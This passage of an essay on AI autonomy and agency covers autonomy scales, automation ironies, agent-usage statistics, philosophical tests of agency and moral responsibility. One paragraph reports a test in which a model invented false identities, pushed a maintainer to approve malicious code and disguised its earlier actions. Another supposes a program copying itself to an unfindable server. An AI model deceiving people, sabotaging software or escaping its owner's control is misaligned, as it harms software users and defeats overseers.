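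The driving scale applies to purchasing only by analogy, but unlike the others, it addresses what happens when the person in charge is unavailable, such as a manager on holiday. An order for valves can usually wait for the manager's answer, so the purchasing program needs nobody on standby, whereas a car cannot stop in the fast lane to wait for one.

The ten levels also combine properties that can vary independently, such as whether a machine decides for itself to act and whether it reports what it did. A program that watches the stock and decides for itself whether to order at all belongs at level 10 by the first property. If it also reports every order to the manager, it belongs at level 7 by the second.

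Splitting the job into functions helps to find faults. If the program misread a need for 100 valves as a need for 100 boxes of 100, the mistake would be in the analysis. The spending limit applies to the decision, so it would catch the mistake only if the order exceeded the limit.

### Objections to levels

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military technology, argues in *Army of None* (2018) that people use "autonomy" for three separate things: the task a machine performs, its relationship to the people around it while it performs that task, and the sophistication of its decision-making. These can vary independently. A thermostat runs unsupervised but makes very simple decisions, and a chess program can make very sophisticated decisions while only advising a player. A single autonomy score wouldn't show which of the three had been measured. Scharre's point matters most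 for weapons, where the task may be to find a target or to attack it.

In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman, Matthew Johnson and David Woods divide autonomy into self-sufficiency, the ability to look after oneself, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A toddler alone in a kitchen is self-directed but hardly self-sufficient, while an experienced buyer who needs a countersignature on every order is capable of doing the job but has little freedom to act. They also object to treating autonomy as a component that one can install, because a machine's self-sufficiency depends on the task and the setting. For example, a warehouse robot that works well on a flat floor may fail on gravel.

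The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, had reached a practical version of this conclusion in July 2012, when it told the department to stop using levels of autonomy and to specify, for each capability, which decisions fall to people and which to the machine. The split can change within a single mission. For example, a drone may take off and land by itself but fly a route that someone on the ground keeps changing. The board thought levels directed attention to the computer when the design problem was how people and the computer would work together.

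These objections apply more strongly to some scales than to others. The 2000 scheme already gives each function its own number. The SAE levels cover only driving, which removes much of Scharre's complaint, and a driver can use them to judge whether it is all right to stop watching the road. The objections are much more serious for a scale that has to cover every possible agent doing every possible job.

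Lucy Suchman and Jutta Weber take the criticism further in *Human–machine autonomies* (2016), which traces ideas of autonomy through cybernetics and robotics. With weapons in mind, they argue that autonomy should be analysed as a property of arrangements of people and machines, not of the machine alone. The valve order partly supports this view. The program could buy 10,000 valves only because somebody had given it a supplier's account, the supplier's staff filled orders without asking questions, and the finance department paid the invoices. But a manager who wants to stop the orders still needs to know some facts about the code itself, beginning with whether it will stop on command.

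### Autonomy as the absence of authority

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, September 2026) proposes a definition of autonomy that does not depend on supervision. It calls an agent autonomous only if nobody holds a mandate over it. A mandate is an authorisation that says what the agent may do on someone's behalf and that this person can revoke. An agent under a mandate is delegated, however long it runs unattended. The definition does not depend on where the agent's goals came from, which was Kant's criterion, or on ownership. An autonomous agent still has an owner, who can shut it down and is responsible for it. Ferreira's example of an autonomous agent is a program that learns a game by playing against itself, and his example of a delegated one is a coding agent completing a task for a developer.

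The purchasing program, if it qualifies as an agent at all, is delegated under this definition. It would be delegated whether its limit were zero or $5 million, so a manufacturer cannot use the definition to decide how closely to watch the program.

Stranger results arise because being entitled to stop a machine is different from being able to stop it. Suppose the program copied itself to a rented server that the manufacturer could not find. The manufacturer could still revoke the mandate on paper, so the program would still count as delegated, although most people would call it more autonomous than ever. A game-playing program confined to one computer would count as autonomous, even though its owner could unplug it at any moment.

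If the manufacturer instead went out of business and was dissolved while the program kept sending orders, nobody would be left to hold a mandate. Under this proposal, the program would then become autonomous without any change to its code. A status can change in this way, as when a person is widowed, and it is useful to ask who still has authority over abandoned software. Ferreira requires every agent to have an identifiable owner with an effective power to shut it down, and the abandoned program might not have one. The proposal is useful as an account of authority, but it needs a different word, because people who ask how autonomous a system is usually want to know what it will do without supervision.

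### What automation leaves for people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that giving a person less to do often makes the job harder, contrary to the assumption behind most of the scales. She was writing mainly about operators of industrial plant. Designers automate because they think people are unreliable, but they automate only what they know how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that were too difficult for the designer.

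Two of the tasks left to the operator are monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and the operator gets no practice while the machine does the work. It also requires knowing what state the plant is in. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get the feel of the process, but an operator summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so the operator sees nothing wrong until the controller reaches its limit.

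She also saw a difficulty with asking people to check a computer's decisions. If the computer is used because it decides faster or better than the operator, the operator cannot follow its reasoning in real time and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. She concluded that the most reliable automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Wheeler, who draws on the investigators' preliminary report, the software detected her about six seconds before impact but classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. It determined that the car needed to brake hard about one second before impact. Uber had disabled emergency braking while the software was driving, because false alarms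 might have made the car behave erratically. That left emergency braking to the safety driver, who had spent the trip with almost nothing to do. The National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found in its final report that the driver had been looking at her phone.

Bainbridge's argument undermines the idea that a person on standby is a safeguard in itself. Feng and colleagues raise the same worry about their level 4, where an approver who has lost interest may approve whatever the agent proposes. Bainbridge's argument does not show that automation makes things worse overall, since a plant or a car might still have fewer accidents with it.

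### How long AI agents run unattended

Figures now exist on how people supervise AI agents, at least those that write software. Most come from companies that sell the agents. The usual unit of measurement is the turn, which runs from a person's instruction until the agent stops.

Most turns are short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports a median of about 45 seconds for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Liu, Qiu and colleagues' *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (2026) found a median of 63 seconds across 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions in the United States during the first week of June 2026. Nine in ten Copilot turns ended within about six and a half minutes, but the mean was slightly longer than that because a few turns lasted a very long time.

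Anthropic reports that the 99.9th percentile length of Claude Code turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. It notes that the rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' habits had changed as well as the software.

Use is heaviest inside the AI companies. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 11 June 2026 the median OpenAI employee had the company's Codex agent running for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile the figure was about 71 hours a day, the equivalent of three agents running around the clock, because the total adds up agents working in parallel. Totals were much lower outside OpenAI, where about two-thirds of users never had two agents working at once in the week of the study. Running time doesn't measure how long agents work unattended, since an employee may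 watch all 2.5 hours but is very unlikely to watch all 71.

Liu and colleagues also report that the agent, not the user, initiated 87 percent of calls to the AI model. This figure is weak evidence of independence because it follows almost entirely from how they count. They attribute exactly one call in each turn to the user and every later call to the agent, even if the user is reading along.

In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues gathered from open-source developers, users interrupted the agent on only 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns. They pushed back against what it had done after about 46 percent of prompts, so they mostly let it finish before objecting. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, 57 percent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, and 65 percent wanted it to check in before changing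 critical code.

People supervise an agent differently as they gain experience with it. Claude Code asks for approval of every action unless the user turns that off. Anthropic found that newer users let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to over 40 percent among people who had used it for around 750 sessions. Turning approvals off moves a user from level 5 to level 6 or 7 on the 1978 scale. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 percent of turns to about 9, which Anthropic takes as a sign that experienced users are monitoring actively. They may be, but part of the rise occurs because users who have turned approvals off can no longer stop the agent by refusing a step and have to interrupt it instead. The interruption rate also doesn't show how closely users were watching during the other 91 percent of turns, a question Bainbridge would raise.

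An average over a whole session also doesn't show who decided what. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions and finds that people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. The four-function scheme of 2000 was meant to show this sort of difference. Claude itself classified the decisions, so the percentages are rough. The agent took about eight actions per instruction when users kept control of execution and about 16 when it controlled the planning.

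These figures leave out agents that run unattended, which are the ones most worth measuring. Both of Anthropic's studies of Claude Code cover only interactive sessions, and Johnston and colleagues exclude agents running as part of a batch script. Neither would include an agent that starts on a schedule, as a purchasing program might. Anthropic did look more widely at single actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. It judged that 73 percent of these actions appeared to have a human involved in some way and that only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. Its example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, so sending an order to a supplier would presumably count as well.

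### What a system can do alone and what it may do alone

None of these figures measures ability. The best-known measure of ability is the time horizon, published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. It is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Anthropic cites METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. METR has since estimated 16 hours or more for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, but says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

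The gap between five hours and a median turn of 45 seconds is weak evidence that users allow models less latitude than they can handle. Anthropic draws that conclusion, which may be true, while warning that the two figures are not directly comparable. The five hours are a person's working time. A model might finish the same task in ten minutes, and its turn would then be short because it was fast, not because anyone held it back. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* also uses human working time in its finding that more than 70 percent of Codex users in May 2026 gave it at least one task that would take a person over an hour. The five-hour figure also reflects success only half the time, on test problems with no consequences, which is a poor reason to trust a model with something like a company's bank details.

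Permission and ability can also change separately, since a lower spending limit would not make the program any better or worse at estimating stock. Feng and colleagues insist on this distinction, but their proposed test for autonomy does not fully preserve it. They would start an agent on a set of tasks with no user, add help step by step until it passes, and assign its level by how much help it needed. An agent could get a low level because its designers told it to ask before acting, or because it could not do the tasks without help. An agent told to ask might do well without that restriction, while an agent that lacks the ability needs a restriction and may not have one, like a program that can misjudge an order by a factor of 100 and is free to spend $5,000 at a time.

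## What makes a machine an agent

A program that orders 100 times too many valves affects the storeroom, but that effect is not enough to show that the program acted, and neither are its permissions or abilities. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests for agency. These tests give different results even for a thermostat, which turns a heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough.

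### Reasons

The standard theory ties action to intention. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, traces its modern form to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. Anscombe argued that an action is intentional if one can ask "Why?" about it in the sense that calls for the agent's reasons. Davidson argued that a reason pairs a favourable attitude, such as wanting a warm room, with a belief, such as that turning on the heater will warm it, and that the pair has to cause the action. Someone who wants a warm room and believes the heater will warm it, but accidentally knocks the switch with her elbow, hasn't turned the heater on intentionally, because her desire and belief didn't cause the movement.

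A thermostat turns the heater on because a metal strip bends as it cools and closes a circuit. This is a cause but not a reason, since the thermostat has no attitude to warmth. Orders placed by a purchasing program that consists of a few lines of code and a reorder point also have causes but not reasons. A program that runs on a language model is harder to classify because, when asked why it placed an order, it will probably produce a sensible sentence about winter demand. On Davidson's account, that sentence gives the program's reason only if it describes what actually produced the order, and a model, like a person, can generate a plausible explanation unrelated to the actual cause.

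Having reasons requires having beliefs, and it is not obvious how to tell whether a machine has any. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, borrows a list of conditions from work on animal minds. A belief must be independent enough of any one desire to combine with others, have parts that stand for things and their properties, and change with new evidence. If a program stores the fact that 42 valves are left and uses it only to trigger a reorder, the record fails the first condition. It would look much more like a belief if it also led the program to offer spare valves to a sister factory and to correct an auditor's figures. Dung adds that acting for reasons may require the ability to reflect on them and endorse or reject them.

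### Prediction

*Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) reports that some philosophers think it was a mistake to make agency depend on mental states at all, because it is so hard to say whether a machine has them. Daniel Dennett kept beliefs and desires but made the conditions for having them easier to meet. He held that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them to it, which he called taking the intentional stance, is a good way to predict what it will do, and that nothing further has to be found inside it.

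Dung applies this test to some simple objects. A table does nothing, so there is nothing to predict. Saying that a pocket calculator wants the right answer adds nothing, because it doesn't keep seeking or maintaining any state of affairs. But supposing that a chess program wants to capture the queen can help predict its next move.

The thermostat is a borderline case. It maintains the room's temperature, bringing it back to 20 degrees after somebody opens a window, and a guest who knows nothing about wiring can predict this by supposing that it wants the room at 20. An electrician can predict it just as easily from the metal strip. The thermostat therefore counts as an agent if ascribing a desire to it only has to be useful, but probably not if doing so has to be the best available method of prediction.

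The purchasing program does better. Ascribing to it a desire to keep 100 valves on the shelf predicts its orders well until it buys 10,000. Adding a false belief that the supplier sells parts singly, when it actually sells them in boxes of 100, explains that order and predicts that the program will buy 5,000 washers when the storeroom needs 50. The manufacturer learns something useful from the ascription if that prediction comes true; otherwise, the "belief" was only another name for the mistake.

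MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. They start with a guess at the system's goal and model how something pursuing that goal would behave at each level of competence, assuming as little else about it as possible. They pick the level that best predicts what the system really does, then calculate how much better the prediction is than random guessing. For a single choice among *n* options, the score is

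score = average of log *p* − log(1/*n*)

where *p* is the probability that the best-fitting model gave to whatever the system chose, and the logarithms are natural ones.

In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right and heads towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best model gives probability 0.8 to the cheese side, so the average of log *p* is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always heads towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and so does a thermostat that always chooses correctly between on and off. The purchasing program can choose any quantity up to 12,500 valves without approval, so its maximum is log 12,500, or about 9.4.

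A good thermostat scores higher than a fairly good mouse because the score measures how much evidence there is that the system is pursuing the goal rather than behaving at random. Hitting one quantity out of 12,500 is much stronger evidence than picking the right one of two switch positions. A system that cannot affect the goal, such as a thermostat with a cut wire, scores zero, as it should. More surprisingly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues note that giving such cases a negative score would fix this.

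### Sensing, learning and staying alive

Computer scientists have usually required less of a machine before calling it an agent. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser proposed in 1996 that an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and by acting affects what it will sense later. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) reproduces this definition alongside six others. The thermostat meets the definition because it senses cold, turns on the heater and then senses the warmth. The purchasing program does too, because the valves it orders eventually show up in the stock figures it reads. A program that prints a price list every morning does not, because printing the list does not affect tomorrow's prices.

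The phrase "its own agenda" is ambiguous. If it means whatever agenda the machine follows, a thermostat has one, so almost any controller is an agent. If the machine must have chosen the agenda, neither the thermostat nor the program is an agent.

According to *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders's 2004 account of agency requires interactivity (the system and its surroundings affect each other), autonomy (it works without direct outside control) and adaptability (it learns from experience). The account does not require an agent to have goals. An ordinary thermostat doesn't qualify because it can't adapt, but one that learns when the household gets up does.

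Floridi and Sanders apply these conditions at a chosen level of description, and the choice can change whether a machine counts as an agent. To the people in the house, the learning thermostat adapts. An engineer reading the code sees a fixed rule for averaging the times at which people got up, so at that level the thermostat doesn't adapt. Both descriptions are correct, but a storeroom manager who wants to know what the program will do next month needs the view from outside.

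In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set much stricter requirements for agency, based on living things. According to Fourie, there are three. The system must distinguish itself from its surroundings, without relying on an observer to draw the boundary. It must be an active source of its interactions with those surroundings. And it must have its own norms, which come from what it needs to continue existing.

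A bacterium meets all three conditions because it maintains its own membrane, swims towards food and dies if it fails. The manufacturer set the thermostat's boundary, and a freezing room does the thermostat no harm. The purchasing program starts orders by itself, but engineers decide whether "the program" includes the server and the supplier's account, and an empty shelf is bad for the factory, not the software. Jonas made a similar objection to feedback machines. A program that had to pay for its own server from the money it saved would come nearer to meeting the third condition, because enough bad orders would stop it running.

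Whether current AI systems count as agents depends heavily on how strictly one reads that condition. Wissuchek and Zschech merge the 2004 and 2009 accounts and conclude that systems built on large models satisfy the combined conditions more fully than any earlier kind of AI. Fourie reports that Barandiaran himself, writing with Almendros, concluded that current language models are not agents. The disagreement is largely over the meaning of "normativity". Wissuchek and Zschech take it to mean that goals guide the system's behaviour, which is true even of a thermostat. Fourie's version, in which the norms come from the system's own conditions of existence, fits Barandiaran's conclusion better, and it is hard to think of any software now in use that meets it.

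### A test by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing what to do, if its actions affected the world differently. This test does not depend on minds or metabolism. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit counts as an agent, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe does not, since it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

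Their worked example again involves a mouse and some cheese. The mouse starts in the middle of three squares and heads left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it headed for with probability *p* = 0.75 and slides to the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

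and if it heads left, the chance is 0.30. A mouse that wants cheese therefore heads right.

The experimenter now changes the mouse's surroundings but not the mouse. Moving the cheese so that it is usually on the left (*q* = 0.1) reduces the value of heading right to 0.30, and a mouse that has had enough trials to learn this will head left. Suppose the experimenter then moves the cheese back so that it is usually on the right, but makes the ice so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way three times out of four (*p* = 0.25). Heading right is again worth 0.30, so the mouse heads left and relies on the slide to carry it right. A clockwork mouse that always heads right would have done just as well at the start, but it would not switch in either case.

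Kenton and colleagues express this as a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first changes the second. The mouse's choice affects its position, which affects whether it gets the cheese. Each variable has a mechanism that determines how it responds to the others. The mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the placement of the cheese. To test whether one mechanism affects another, the experimenter changes the first, holds all the others fixed, and draws an arrow if the second responds. Arrows run from the ice and from the cheese to the mouse's rule. Most physical systems have no arrows between mechanisms. In a series of gutters, tilting one does not change the tilt of the next.

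Two more experiments distinguish goals from means. In the first, the experimenter hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse no longer has a reason to adjust to the ice, so its position was only a means. The cheese is the last variable in the chain, so the mouse cannot be responding to the cheese's location for the sake of anything later, and the procedure labels the cheese as the goal. In the second, the experimenter picks the mouse up and puts it down at random, so that its choice has no effect. If the mouse's rule then stops responding to the cheese, it had been responding because of what the choice would bring about. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies the decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally.

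They imagine replacing the thermostat's heater with a cooler. The thermostat would still switch the device on whenever the room was cold, making the room colder, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. They reach the same conclusion about most programs trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), because the program stops adapting once training is finished.

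An equivalent change for the purchasing program would be a supplier switching from single valves to boxes of 100. A buying clerk who knew about this would order one box. A program that still asked for 100 would receive 10,000 valves, and another 10,000 the next time. The second order is more informative than the first. The first doesn't show much, because the test requires that the system has had a chance to learn of the change, and a clerk who hadn't been told would have made the same mistake.

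### Where the test depends on the model

The outcome depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the graph omits a decision, the procedure assigns it to whatever comes next in the chain. Suppose a manager chooses the quantities and the program only sends them. The quantities on the program's orders change when the supplier changes its packaging, so in a graph without the manager, the program appears to be the agent.

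The number of agents identified also depends on how detailed the graph is. Kenton and colleagues analyse a learning system in which one part chooses actions and another rates them. A detailed graph of this system contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser graph contains only one agent. The procedure can also give wrong results when its assumptions fail. For example, it identifies a person and a robot who share a goal as one agent, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge is incorrect.

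MacDermott and colleagues object that somebody has to decide by hand which variables are mechanisms, and that the test gives only a yes or no answer. The first objection is serious for a program that runs on a language model. Training has usually finished by the time anyone uses the model, so in one sense the program's rule never changes. But if the program reads in the catalogue that valves now come in boxes of 100, it may well order one box. If the graph treats the catalogue as an ordinary variable, a fixed rule has produced a different output from a different input, and the program hasn't adapted. If the graph treats the catalogue as the way the program finds out that a mechanism has changed, the program has passed the test. Both graphs describe the same software, but the second is more useful to a manufacturer, who mainly wants to know whether the order will be right after the supplier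 changes something.

Drawing the graph carefully can still expose mistakes. Earlier work had suggested that a content recommender would have no incentive to shift people's opinions if it aimed at clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that engineers would commonly build that model from past clicks. How people's opinions respond to the content then affects the model's predictions, which in turn affect the recommender's policy, so the recommender may be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

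### Profiles instead of a verdict

Researchers have recently tended to ask how much agency a system has, and of what kind. Chai and Railton profile a system by seven capacities, and Dung by five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Dung adopts some older theories whole, using Dennett's test for minimal goal-directedness and the standard theory for intentionality. A system can do well on one dimension and badly on another, and Dung thinks there need not always be an answer to which of two systems has more agency overall.

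Several of his dimensions have higher and lower levels. A purchasing program that places large orders on Mondays because they have tended to work out is acting from habit. One that predicts how each possible order would affect the stock, and picks the order with the best expected result, is goal-directed in a stronger sense. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without help. A language model that only outputs text has none, and a person with locked-in syndrome has very little but may have all the other dimensions. The thermostat has more efficacy than the purchasing program because it heats the room unaided, while the program needs the supplier's staff to pack the valves.

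Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. The autonomy scale adapts the SAE driving levels. Efficacy combines how much a system can change with whether it acts in a simulation, in the real world through human intermediaries, or in the physical world directly. Goal complexity runs from a single goal pursued directly to goals the system generates itself. Generality runs from one task to everything a human mind can do. The first four rows of the table give their scores for systems that are now several years old. The last two rows apply the same scales to the purchasing program and the thermostat.

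| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Purchasing program | 4 | 2 or 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Thermostat | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

A single score would hide the difference between AlphaGo and Waymo. Both are specialists that can do a great deal unsupervised, but AlphaGo can only affect a game of Go, whereas a Waymo car can hit a pedestrian. The profile describes a system as people have set it up, not the underlying model, so giving the model new tools can quickly change the profile.

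Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want regulators to use each dimension differently. More autonomy calls for closer supervision, and more efficacy calls for stronger safety measures. Greater goal complexity makes a system harder to check. One can compare a program's summary of a document with a human's, but a plan that unfolds over months and balances several aims is much harder to judge. Generality affects whether rules for one industry are enough.

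The thermostat row suggests that the scales need work. The thermostat gets the same efficacy score as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, because a small effect in the physical world and a moderate effect through human intermediaries both score 3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the efficacy scores as rough guides that need refinement. The thermostat also scores only 1 for autonomy, although it works unattended, because level 1 is for systems that automate a single task, which is a limit on generality.

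Profiles also do not fully remove the yes-or-no question. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that something with no goal is not an agent, so somebody still has to decide whether the thermostat has one. People who use profiles also disagree about what belongs in them. *Active Inference* (2026) proposes measuring intentionality, rationality and explainability, and treats autonomy as roughly the same as intentionality. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) adopts Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition for its experiments but varies only autonomy, so "more agency" there means "more autonomy". Readers who compare results across such papers should check which dimension changed.

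### Whether present AI systems are agents

Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, argues that AI systems have no agency in any meaningful sense. He holds that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of acting otherwise, a moment of conscious decision, and responsibility. He says that AI systems have their purposes set from outside and behave deterministically, and that ChatGPT's answers vary because its developers built in some randomness. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also deny that current systems have genuine agency, partly because these systems work within the rigid boundaries of objectives that people programmed.

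The best reply to Rehak is that something can pursue a purpose wherever that purpose came from. A junior buyer gets her purchasing targets from her employer and her appetite from evolution, and she still acts when she places an order or eats lunch. Rehak could answer that she accepted the targets and could have refused them. That is true, but being able to accept or refuse a purpose is a matter of self-government, which is a higher standard than agency. A dog acts when it digs up a bone, even though it did not choose to like bones.

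People also do not set all of a system's purposes. Fourie cites a report by Britain's AI Security Institute on a cybersecurity test of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that was unreleased at the time. To reach its assigned goal, the model invented several false identities, tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code, and altered its earlier activity to look harmless when challenged. Nobody had programmed those intermediate goals. Fourie calls this evidence anecdotal, and people still set the final goal, so the example weakens Rehak's argument without refuting it.

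Rehak's claim that AI systems contain no internal representation at all is the least convincing. Dung describes a kind of reinforcement learning in which the system represents what each action would lead to and how valuable the result would be, and uses this to choose an action. The philosopher Patrick Butlin thinks this is enough for acting on reasons. Dung does not go that far, but such systems are designed to have these representations.

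The remaining criteria are consciousness and responsibility. Nobody knows how to establish whether an AI system is conscious, and philosophers disagree about whether agency requires consciousness. Toddlers are not held responsible for what they do, so requiring responsibility would imply that they never act. Rehak's conclusion that AI systems lack agency therefore depends on accepting a demanding definition from the start. His practical worry is that talk of "agents" distracts from the organisations that build and deploy them. This worry is sound under any definition, because a manufacturer can be answerable for an order whether or not its program acted.

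Other sceptics think the word "agentic" has no philosophical significance. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, quote Mussgnug's description of it as a technical term that does not signal "any philosophical notion of moral or epistemic agency". This is a fair description of how engineers and salespeople use the word. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, also notes that AI researchers often describe agents without presupposing subjectivity or robust moral responsibility. But this use of the word is not evidence for or against agency in the machines it describes.

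Cheong and colleagues consider both senses, and one of their examples shows why. A coding agent that adds a feature to an app also determines how long the feature keeps people's data and whether personal details end up in the logs. A developer then approves the whole change, but perhaps no person deliberately made those choices. To apply Kenton and colleagues' test, one could ask whether the agent would have set a different retention period if it had learned that keeping data longer would break the law. If so, there is some reason to say that the agent chose the period; otherwise, perhaps nobody did.

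## Moral agency and who answers for a machine's act

If a coding agent sets a retention period that leads to a leak of personal details, the people affected will want to know who is to blame, and they are unlikely to care whether the agent passed any test of agency. But causing harm is not enough for blame. A passer-by injured by a loose roof tile will not blame the tile, though she may blame a landlord who had ignored it for years.

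### The usual conditions of responsibility

Philosophers usually say that people are morally responsible for something only if they had control over it and knew what they were doing, or should have known. A buyer who never opened the catalogue can't excuse a bad order by saying she didn't know the valves came in boxes. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza (1998) argue that people control what they do if it comes from a process of their own that responds to reasons, including some moral ones. A compulsive thief who would take a watch even with a policeman standing next to him doesn't meet this condition.

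The purchasing program could partly meet these requirements. Nobody forces it to pick one quantity over another, it has the stock figures, and a well-made version would order less if the price doubled. It is harder to tell whether the program responds to moral reasons. If a program built on a language model refuses to order from a supplier that uses forced labour, its behaviour may not show whether it is responding to the wrong done to the workers or only reproducing what people tend to write about such cases. Psychopaths raise a similar problem, since some can recite moral rules without caring about them, and philosophers disagree about how far they are to blame.

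Peter Strawson connected responsibility with reactions such as resentment and gratitude. Resenting a program that can't feel guilty or make amends seems pointless.

### Accountability without responsibility

Floridi and Sanders, whose account of agency does not require goals, do not require a moral agent to have a mind either. Floridi's *Artificial agents and their moral nature* calls this "mind-less morality" and allows for moral agents without free will, mental states or responsibility.

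The method is to choose an observable feature of the agent's behaviour and set a threshold for it. The agent is morally good if all its actions stay within the threshold, and evil insofar as they violate it. For the purchasing program, the observable might be the number of valves ordered divided by the number needed, with a threshold of two. The valve order scores 100, so the program is accountable, which for Floridi and Sanders means that it is the source of the wrong and that people may correct it by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. They compare such agents to search-and-rescue dogs, which are a source of good even though the search is only a game to them.

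This is useful in practice because the manufacturer can deal with a harmful program without first settling whether it has a mind. The objection is that being accountable normally means having to give an account to somebody entitled to demand one. Without that requirement, any cause of harm that someone can fix would count as accountable, including a burst pipe. Floridi and Sanders could reply that a pipe is not an agent, because it does not adapt or work by itself. But a program can do both without answering to anyone, so the objection seems right about the word. The advice to correct harmful programs is sound whether or not we call them accountable.

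Another worry is that designers could escape blame. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* distinguishes the user's view of a program from the designer's, which includes the table of instructions that controls it. The paper argues that a program that cannot modify this table is not a moral agent, and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. Brey (2014) proposes the term "moral factors" for the parts of a network of people and things that have moral implications. A spending limit is a moral factor in this sense, although nobody would blame it.

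### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. He began with the ordinary practice, in which the operator is responsible for the results if a machine behaves as its operating manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. The manual can be unwritten, as it is for a candle. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle properly is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.

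His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own rules, so its maker can no longer predict or fully check what it will do.
3. Its operator can't either, because the manual cannot describe behaviour that the machine has yet to learn, and the machine may be too fast or too well informed for anyone to supervise.
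4. So nobody has enough control to be responsible for some of the harm these machines do.

Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. Because the lift learns by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable and do not show that anyone built it badly. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually fall, but cannot predict any particular journey. Matthias thought society would not give up such machines and would have to find another way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

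Many current AI systems do not literally fit the second premise, because their training has finished before anyone uses them. But Matthias also relied on the fact that a neural network contains no readable list of what it has learned, so engineers have to infer it from tests, and this is still a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* adds that complexity makes it harder to establish afterwards what happened. This is a separate difficulty, because someone may be responsible even if nobody can identify them.

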